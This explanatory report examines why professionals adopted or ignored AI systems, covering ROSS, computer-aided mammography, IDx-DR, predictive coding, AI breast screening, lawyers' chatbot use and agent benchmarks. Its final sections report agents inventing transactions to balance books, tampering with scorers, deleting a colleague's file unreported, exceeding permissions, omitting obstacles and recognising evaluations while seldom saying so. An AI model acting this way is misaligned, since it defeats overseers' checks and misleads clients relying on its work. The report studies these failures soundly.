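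Thomson Reuters sued ROSS for copyright infringement in May 2020. ROSS's founders said within a day that the lawsuit was interfering with their chances of raising money or merging with another company. In December they announced that ROSS would close its service at the end of January 2021. According to LawNext, they said the lawsuit had stopped them from raising another round of funding. Insurance covered the legal costs, so by their account the main damage was the lost investment.

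According to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Pioneer ROSS to Close, Marking End of Era*, ROSS probably would not have survived as an independent company anyway. ROSS's techniques had been cutting-edge in 2016 and 2017 but had not been for a couple of years. By then LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had similar technology and far more legal data. After six years ROSS had only 15 people listed on LinkedIn, and it was unclear how many large firms still used it.

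The two accounts are compatible. The lawsuit probably explains why ROSS closed when it did, and even Artificial Lawyer described it as the deciding factor. Stronger competitors help explain why the company had so little to fall back on. Neither account is proof, because the founders had an interest in blaming Thomson Reuters and Artificial Lawyer had no usage figures. Some staff may have left because of the lawsuit, which would make the count of 15 misleading.

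Montgomery-Reeves notes that some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS, which advertised itself as a direct alternative at similar prices. This is some evidence that customers valued the product. It also helped Thomson Reuters in court, because copying is harder to defend when it produces a substitute for the original.

The court took more than four years to rule against ROSS. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely declined to decide the case without a jury, but he changed his mind while preparing for a trial set for August 2024, as Crouch (2025) explains. In February 2025 he ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, according to LawNext (2025).

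A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". On December 2 it refused to rehear the appeal, and ROSS's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

The courts' rulings count against the founders' description of the lawsuit as "spurious", though the courts did not decide whether ROSS gave good answers. The rulings also complicate the commercial explanation, because the price and speed at which ROSS competed depended partly on material it had no right to copy. If ROSS had paid lawyers to write every question without using the headnotes, its product would probably have cost more and come out later.

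### What commercial causes explain

Commercial causes explain the end of some companies much better than they explain low use of AI across a profession. ROSS arranged for its customers to move to three rival research services, and lawyers could buy similar technology from the large publishers. Its closure therefore can't explain why so few American lawyers reported using AI in 2020. That survey result also came before the closure.

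An important reason ScaleFactor ran out of willing investors was that its software could not do enough of the work. The first premise, that the system has the ability its maker claims, had failed, and the failure showed up as a high wage bill. LawGeex is a mixed case, because its software could find familiar clauses, but large clients wanted people to stand behind the result, and those people made the business harder to expand.

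Payment probably explains more than competition does, particularly in American radiology. Some of the radiologists who saw no benefit in AI in 2020 may have meant that the software would cost their practice money without bringing in extra fees. The survey figures don't separate them from those who thought AI would not help patients.

Several of the best-documented projects were well funded, including Watson at MD Anderson, Google's eye screening in Thailand and the large firms' audit analytics. More funding might have kept ROSS in business, but it would not have made Watson's advice more useful to cancer doctors or resolved Norwegian auditors' uncertainty about what their inspectors would accept.

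## Systems that were adopted, with and without good evidence

Most of the systems examined so far never entered routine use, so they can't show whether the five premises are needed for adoption. If they are, a system should not spread when any premise fails, and it should spread when all five hold. Professionals did adopt several systems, but the history of those systems fits neither prediction well.

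### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

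Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) helped. They compared 495,818 screening mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it from 2003 to 2009. The study covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists, and the researchers used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

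| | With CAD | Without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The small differences in overall sensitivity and specificity could easily be due to chance. The drop among the 107 radiologists was statistically significant, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it because it comes from a subgroup. The study was not randomised, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult images. Still, it was easily large enough to detect an improvement in sensitivity close to the 20% that some supporters had claimed. The only clear increase was in the detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.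 Some of them would never have caused harm, so finding more is not clearly a benefit.

Early laboratory studies found that CAD often marked the cancers on selected mammograms, but cancer is rare in screening. Even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women screened, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to dismiss two to four false marks per woman without also dismissing the mark on the missed cancer.

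At the time of the study, Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at more than $400 million a year. Their figures imply about 26 million CAD screenings a year, which would make the average payment around $16. Joshua Fenton, a doctor at the University of California, Davis, responded to the study with a commentary, which The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015).

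The timing is good circumstantial evidence that payment drove the spread of CAD, though American clinics were also switching from film to digital images, which probably made the software easier to add. *AI in radiology*, a letter comparing Taiwan with Europe, reports that over 90% of Taiwanese hospitals also use CAD for mammography, mainly to speed up reading, and calls the evidence for it modest.

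For an American clinic, CAD satisfied the last two premises. The regulator had approved it, a radiologist remained responsible for every reading, and insurers covered the cost. It failed the third because radiologists did not perform better with it.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, had much better evidence but spread much less. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abramoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. Staff with standardised training took the photographs, and the software decided without a doctor whether each patient had more than mild disease. A specialist reading centre judged the same patients from wider, stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans. The centre therefore had more information than the software, unlike the panel that graded Google's original test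 images.

Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. Because there were only 198 true cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%. The software could give a result for 96.1% of patients, which suggests that poor photographs were a much smaller problem than in the Thai clinics that used Google's system.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first AI system allowed to diagnose patients without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". So IDx-DR had good support for the first four premises, at least in clinics like those in the trial.

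The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but this doesn't show how many patients they test. If each clinic tested one patient every working day, they would test about 250,000 a year. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* puts the number of Americans with diagnosed diabetes at over 30 million, and medical societies recommend yearly eye examinations for them.

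The insurance claims that Wu and colleagues counted suggest that actual use was far lower, at least until mid-2023. Their count for diabetic retinopathy includes rival products. Scaling it up to cover the claims missing from their database gives roughly 15,000 claims a year. Even ten times that number would have reached only one in 200 Americans with diagnosed diabetes.

The billing code did not come until three years after authorisation, and clinics also needed a camera and trained staff. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a later study, funded by the maker, of a version for a cheaper, handheld camera. That funding suggests the maker regarded the equipment as an obstacle.

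Slow uptake of eye-screening software in general may be partly justified, because good results for one product are weak evidence that others work well. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes a test of seven algorithms on images from American veterans, where sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In a test of eight systems in London, the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If the eight systems were applied to everyone screened in England, the best would remove 77% of cases from the human graders' queue and the worst would remove 26%.

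England's human graders already do well. In that test they correctly identified 96.4% of cases with active disease of the most advanced kind. The main gain from software would be an estimated £8 million to £10 million a year, or about £4 per person screened. Scotland's national programme adopted automated triage in 2011 and Singapore's adopted such a system later, but the review found that most national programmes have not.

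The potential benefit is greater where many patients get no examination at all. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, also described in Retinal Physician, everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. The United States has no national screening programme to buy the technology, despite strong evidence for it and an obvious use.

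### Predictive coding

Predictive coding also had favourable evidence early on. In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack compared it with lawyers and law students reading every document. They used results from a US government-sponsored evaluation of methods for finding documents relevant to a lawsuit. The technology-assisted reviews found relevant documents about as well as the manual reviews, or better, and returned far fewer irrelevant ones.

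Grossman and Cormack's comparison refutes the assumption that reading every document is the most accurate method. It does not show how an ordinary law firm would do with ordinary software, because they chose two of the strongest technology-assisted efforts, one of them led by Cormack.

Courts soon removed the main legal doubt. In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the first such decision in an American court. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) he treated it as settled that a party may choose to use the method. An English court approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016).

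But court approval did not bring predictive coding into general use. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the city wanted to search by keyword, and the employee suing it wanted predictive coding. Judge Peck thought predictive coding was generally the better method but refused to make the city use it. Six years after *Da Silva Moore*, only 10% of American lawyers reported using AI of any kind, though this is only a rough guide to the use of predictive coding because most lawyers never handle a lawsuit with millions of documents.

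Clients could also save money by using cheap contract lawyers for document review, so the software had to beat those lawyers' rates rather than the higher rates of a large firm's own staff.

### AI-supported breast screening

Mammogram software later gained the kind of evidence that CAD had lacked. In Sweden, as in many European countries, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas, as CAD does. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That means 110 readings per 100 examinations instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

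*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
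| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the 18% upper limit narrowly met that target.

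The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It can therefore rise because screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists may have found many of the other additional cancers earlier than they otherwise would have, which could save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

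The mix of cancers is fairly encouraging. *AI-stöd vid Mammografi*, a set of slides by Sjödin (2025), gives increases of 24% for invasive cancers and 51% for in situ cancers. The in situ increase resembles the CAD result, but CAD did not increase the detection of invasive cancers. Saving radiologists' time is also valuable, even if none of the additional detections helped a patient.

Use is growing, though some programmes started before these results and others are still waiting. Denmark's Capital Region began using AI in November 2021, seven months after MASAI started recruiting. It relied on a simulation using 114,421 old examinations (Vejborg, 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). Replacing the radiologists entirely would have raised false positives from 2,107 to 5,825, so the region had AI replace one of the two readers for low-risk mammograms. Procurement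 and installation took three months.

In the first 11 months, radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings, and the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. These figures compare two periods and don't come from a trial, and cancers have more time to develop when women wait longer between screenings. But among women screened 2.33 to 2.66 years apart, the share rose from 0.64% to 0.96%, so longer waits probably don't explain the whole increase. Data on interval cancers are not yet available.

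The remaining radiologist was useful. Radiologists found 14 cancers among the 53,438 examinations that AI had rated as low risk by the end of 2022. Unlike the AI, they could compare each mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

Capio St. Göran, a Stockholm hospital, adopted AI in 2023 after running its own trial. According to Nicholls, radiologists there had been working evenings and weekends to clear queues, and the change eased their workload. Sjödin listed six Swedish regions that planned to follow in May 2025, and Lund University reports that many have now started. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also mentions use in Hungary and some American clinics. In Italy, new guidelines include using AI to decide whether one or two readers are needed, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*.

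Norway is running its own trial, which had recruited about 68,000 of a planned 140,000 women by February 2026, according to *Status Mammografiprogrammet* (2026) from FHI, the country's public health institute. England began a trial called EDITH in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the health service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the current method, according to Zhang's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

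There is a reasonable case for more trials, because Swedish results may not apply in England. England invites women for screening every three years and Sweden every two, so a cancer missed in England has longer to grow before the next screening. But waiting for more trials means that English radiologists will keep reading most mammograms twice for several more years.

Some delays have nothing to do with evidence. A Dutch study found AI good enough to replace the second radiologist in breast screening, with possible savings of several million euros a year, but Dutch screening was not using it. In Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, a researcher named Mann blamed a national IT system that was not ready and needed funding, and pointed out that Swedish regions organise their own screening. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, called the technical requirements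 "a rather low bar". Both may be right, since connecting software to one region's system is much easier than rebuilding a national one.

### Lawyers and generative AI

Lawyers adopted generative AI faster than doctors adopted any of these systems, and with less evidence. Since the jump in the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, three surveys by other organisations have found use by a clear majority of lawyers. One was by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms (LawNext, 2026). The others are Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).

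| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Bar Association, 2024 | 512 lawyers in private practice | Use of AI, which the survey did not define | 30% |
| 8am, September–October 2025 | Over 1,300 legal professionals | Personal use of generative AI for work | 69% |
| Law360, November 2025–January 2026 | 395 law firm lawyers | Use at least once a week | 70% |
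| Bloomberg Law, June 2026 | Over 700 lawyers | Use of AI at work | 83% |

These figures don't form a single trend. About a quarter of 8am's respondents were paralegals, and 83% worked alone or in firms with no more than five lawyers. 8am's figure rose from 31% to 69% in a year, but the 31% was for general-purpose tools and the 69% seems to include legal products as well, so a change in definition may account for part of the jump. Still, four surveys with such different samples are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction.

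Firms have adopted AI more slowly than the people who work in them. In 8am's survey, 46% said their firm had adopted general-purpose AI tools and 34% said it had adopted tools made for legal work. More than half said their firm neither offered training in responsible use nor planned to. MyCase, which 8am owns, forecast in January 2020 that at least half of all lawyers would soon use AI daily, but nearly six years later 28% of 8am's respondents used it daily.

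Lawyers began using AI tools before they trusted them. In the American Bar Association's surveys, use rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, while the share of lawyers worried about accuracy rose from 58% to 75%, according to LawNext's report on the 2024 survey. Law360 found a similar pattern. The number of lawyers who used AI at least three times a week grew, but the share of them who felt positive about it fell from 73% to 51% in a year. Some of that fall may have occurred because less enthusiastic lawyers joined the group.

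Bloomberg Law found that firms adopted AI mainly because of competition, and that AI was "not an efficiency bombshell". In 8am's survey, though, 38% of people who used generative AI said it saved them one to five hours a week, and nearly three-quarters of the law firm users Law360 surveyed said it made their work easier. These are users' own estimates. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* cites a survey of professional services in which only 18% of respondents said their organisation measured the return on its AI.

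A lawyer can try a chatbot in a few minutes, without a new camera, a connection to the firm's records or a manager's approval. The first task can also be safe, such as drafting an email that the lawyer can delete if they dislike it. Drafting correspondence was one of the two most common uses of general-purpose tools in 8am's survey.

### Adopted and justified

The five premises are better understood as conditions for justified use than as a prediction of what professionals will adopt. Adoption depends more directly on convenience, who pays, and how easy the system is to try. American clinics received payment for using CAD. Epic already supplied hospitals' records software when it offered them its sepsis model. A clinic had to buy equipment and train staff before it could test its first patient with IDx-DR.

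The premises still affect adoption when the people choosing a system act on them. England's health service is explicitly waiting for evidence on the first three, and courts and regulators can enforce the fourth. A buyer will usually notice if the fifth fails, but it concerns the gain to whoever pays, and buyers can mistake their own gain for a benefit to others too. A clinic that earned a fee for each use of CAD profited from it, while insurers paid more and patients got no established benefit.

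One objection is that doctors and lawyers know their own work, so their decision to use a tool is evidence that it is valuable. On this view, surveys of use may be more informative than a trial under artificial conditions. The objection has some merit, especially when people pay for a tool themselves and keep using it. The Stockholm radiologists, for example, could see for themselves whether they were still working at weekends.

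But experts can judge a tool from experience only when they can see its effects, and radiologists could use CAD for a whole career without learning whether it made them more accurate. Breast cancer turned up in about five of every 1,000 examinations that Lehman and colleagues studied, so a radiologist who reads 2,000 a year will see about ten cases. If CAD lowered sensitivity from 87.3% to 85.3%, that radiologist would miss one more cancer every five years, and might never hear about it.

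Lawyers' experience with AI is good evidence of how well it does some tasks, but poor evidence for others. Anyone who has written thousands of letters can judge a drafted letter by reading it. But an invented citation looks real until someone looks up the case, and nothing in the output shows that the software missed a relevant precedent. Widespread use of AI for correspondence is therefore reasonable evidence that it helps with correspondence. Among lawyers who have specialist legal tools, use for legal research is just as common, but it is much weaker evidence that the research is sound.

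## Tests of AI agents on professional work

A lawyer who gets a draft from a chatbot normally reads it before using it. An AI agent does more of the work by itself. If someone asks for a company valuation, the agent might search the client's folders, build the spreadsheet and save a finished report. The advertising for agents resembles that of the 2010s. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, promised "a new standard for professional work".

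Current benchmarks are much closer to real work than the tests of the 2010s, such as a quiz show or a review of five non-disclosure agreements. They show that agents can do a growing share of professional tasks, but they provide much less evidence that an agent will do a given task correctly every time, or that someone will notice its mistakes.

### Where the tasks come from

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from a model and an expert. Each comparison took over an hour.

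GDPval is a much fairer test than most of those in the 2010s. But graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes identify a model by its style (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name). The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, or five per occupation, so a score for lawyers alone would rest on only five tasks, the same as the number of contracts in LawGeex's test.

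GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete. Much of the work in an office is finding out what the client wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval leaves out tasks that require talking to other people or using a firm's proprietary software.

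*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI models. Its 480 tasks were collected from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and agents have to navigate shared files to complete them. The tasks include reviewing contracts and valuing companies in spreadsheets. An automated judge checks the result against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if the result meets every one. No professional does the same tasks for comparison, so the benchmark measures how often agents meet the experts' criteria but not how often a junior lawyer would.

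*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that a paid professional had already completed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Most of the projects are in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and web apps, so the index is only indirect evidence about medicine, law or accounting.

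| Benchmark | What counts as success | Comparison with people | Best score at launch (history) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Experts rate the work as good as or better than an expert's | Same task | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 |
| APEX-Agents | The work meets every criterion | None | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators rate the work as good as or better than a professional's | Same project | 2.5%, October 2025 |

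The tasks in AccountingBench, by contrast, depend on one another. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes how Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, built it from a year of a real business's finances. For each month in turn, a model has to close the books, which means recording the transactions and making the accounts agree with the bank and other records. At launch in 2025, Penrose reported that the better models began well but lost accuracy as unresolved discrepancies built up over the year. Some then invented transactions to make the accounts balance. Those models are now obsolete, but the design remains valuable because few other tests let an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later tasks.

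### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index (16.1% according to The Decoder), while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's score equals about 38 of the index's 240 projects, up from six when the index launched some eight months earlier. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra probably do better.

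The launch scores on GDPval are an even worse guide to current models, because OpenAI's scores were already rising steadily in 2025. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

An AI agent's score depends on its software and settings as well as on the model. EconoTimes reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. The same problem affects professional benchmarks such as APEX-Agents. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, ran APEX-Agents with each model's default reasoning effort. The public leaderboard uses the maximum effort and a newer version of the software, so the two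 sets of scores can't be compared directly.

Several newer tests cover models from the last few months of 2026:

| Test | What the score measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's own work, October | Share of the scoring criteria met | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| GDPx, early November | Score on difficult tasks in 11 fields, including law and finance | 12%, best model |
| ORGWorld, December | Share of simulated workdays completed | 69.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

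The first row comes from *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. This is good evidence against OpenAI's broadest claim, though Epoch's tasks may not resemble an accountant's.

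For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most money. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead on the benchmark's 206 tasks later in November. ORGWorld puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 55.4%, and that 13 of the 18 models completed less than a fifth of their days.

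Scores range from 12% to about 70% mostly because the tests differ. Besides difficulty, the scores depend heavily on whether a test gives credit for partly finished work. Suppose a task has ten criteria and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. It would average 90% if each criterion earned a mark, but would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The stricter score is a better guide to how often a client could use the work without corrections, though the average is useful for seeing how close the agent usually comes.

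In accounting, much of the recent evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. DualEntry, which makes accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, such as bank reconciliation and paying suppliers. The best model was right 77.3% of the time, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) describes a later round in which no model reached 85%. Middling scores help DualEntry's business because the company argues that models need accounting software around them to catch their errors.

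OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) is closer to the demonstrations of the 2010s. Basis, a startup that builds accounting agents, found that GPT-6 Astra finished a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took. The comparison between the two models doesn't show how long an accountant would take or how many of the tabs contained mistakes.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

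A success rate averages over attempts, but a firm that uses an agent for the same job every week needs it to succeed each time. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per run | All of 8 runs succeed | All of 12 runs succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

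An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would complete eight runs without a failure less than half the time. If each run were a monthly close, the agent would have about a 28% chance of closing the books for a year without a failure.

Real errors are not independent, though. A model that misreads an unusual lease clause today will probably misread it tomorrow, because the model, the clause and the instructions haven't changed. Some tasks are reliably easy for an agent and others are beyond it. Three agents could each succeed in 90% of runs overall and still behave very differently:

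| How the successes are spread | Share of tasks with eight successes in eight runs |
| --- | --- |
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, and half succeed 80% of the time | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, and one in ten never does | 90% |

The 43% is therefore the worst case for an agent with that average, as long as one run of a task doesn't affect the next. The third agent would be the easiest to work with if its user could learn which tasks to keep away from it, but its errors would be the hardest to catch by running it again. A firm could look for random mistakes by running an agent twice and examining the cases where the answers differed, but this wouldn't reveal a mistake that the agent made the same way both times.

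In bookkeeping, one month's work affects the next. Suppose a company repays $500 of a loan every month, and in January an agent records the payment as an expense instead of a reduction in the debt. In February it looks up how it recorded the last payment and does the same. By December the accounts overstate the debt by $6,000 and understate the year's profit by the same amount. The most obvious check, comparing the books with the bank balance, finds nothing in any month because the money did leave the account. A test that scored only January would count one wrong entry instead of twelve.

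Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues propose ways to measure these properties in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They separately assess consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the conditions, how predictable failures are, and how much harm failures do. In their tests, reliability had improved only slightly while the models' capabilities had risen much faster. This result fits Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous, though models have changed a good deal since early 2026.

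The measurements are still new. Outside readers found a mistake in how an early version of the study calculated consistency, and the researchers corrected it. The researchers describe their definition of reliability as a working definition for measurement.

### Faults in the scoring

A task taken from a real office can still have a bad scoring rule. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such faults. The checklist covers whether an agent needs the intended skill to solve the task, and whether a passing score means that the agent solved it.

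They found that some well-known benchmarks failed the second check. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. For example, if a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, the company's records should stay the same, and an agent that does nothing also leaves them unchanged. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, ran too few tests on the agents' code, so some faulty code passed.

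Both faults raise scores, but a scoring rule can also be too strict. An automated judge might reject a sound contract review because it raised the main risk under a different heading. A benchmark score could therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which until someone looks through the agents' work. This is the old problem of the reference standard, but it is harder with agents because a tax workbook can be wrong in thousands of ways, whereas a retinal photograph has only a few possible grades.

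### Passing the check without doing the task

The systems of the 2010s could score well for the wrong reasons. For example, the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied could use which hospital an X-ray came from as a clue. But that network could only produce a number for each X-ray, whereas an agent can open files, run programs and change records, which gives it ways to pass a check without doing the task. Researchers call this "reward hacking" or cheating.

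In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

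Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. Its own pages and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
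| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model. The rates are less useful for predicting how often an agent would cheat in a particular office, because they are averages over 25 scenarios. A rate of about 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, a firm whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem, even though the agent looked fairly safe on average.

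Cheating can also inflate test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reviewed how 22 models passed tasks in a set of 23 cybersecurity challenges. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced cheating a lot, but eight models still cheated under the strictest version.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had detected it in 0.3% of its logs from a similar benchmark, according to Kouremetis. Different models and test conditions may explain part of the gap, but NIST had also warned that its review tool could miss cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats its own measured rates as lower bounds for the same reason. The tasks were mostly in computer security, where a successful attack produces a clear signal that an agent can also obtain without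 carrying out the attack. It would probably be harder to fake a contract review graded by an experienced lawyer.

Developers can reduce such behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But progress on one kind of conduct doesn't guarantee progress on another. OpenAI reported in November that in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An accountant would want to know about a missing file even if the rest of the work were perfect. Added instructions substantially reduced these omissions in OpenAI's coding agent.

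### Models that recognise a test

Many current models can detect when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

The latest figure, 96%, is higher still. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports it as the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The two figures come from different tests that don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't show a trend.

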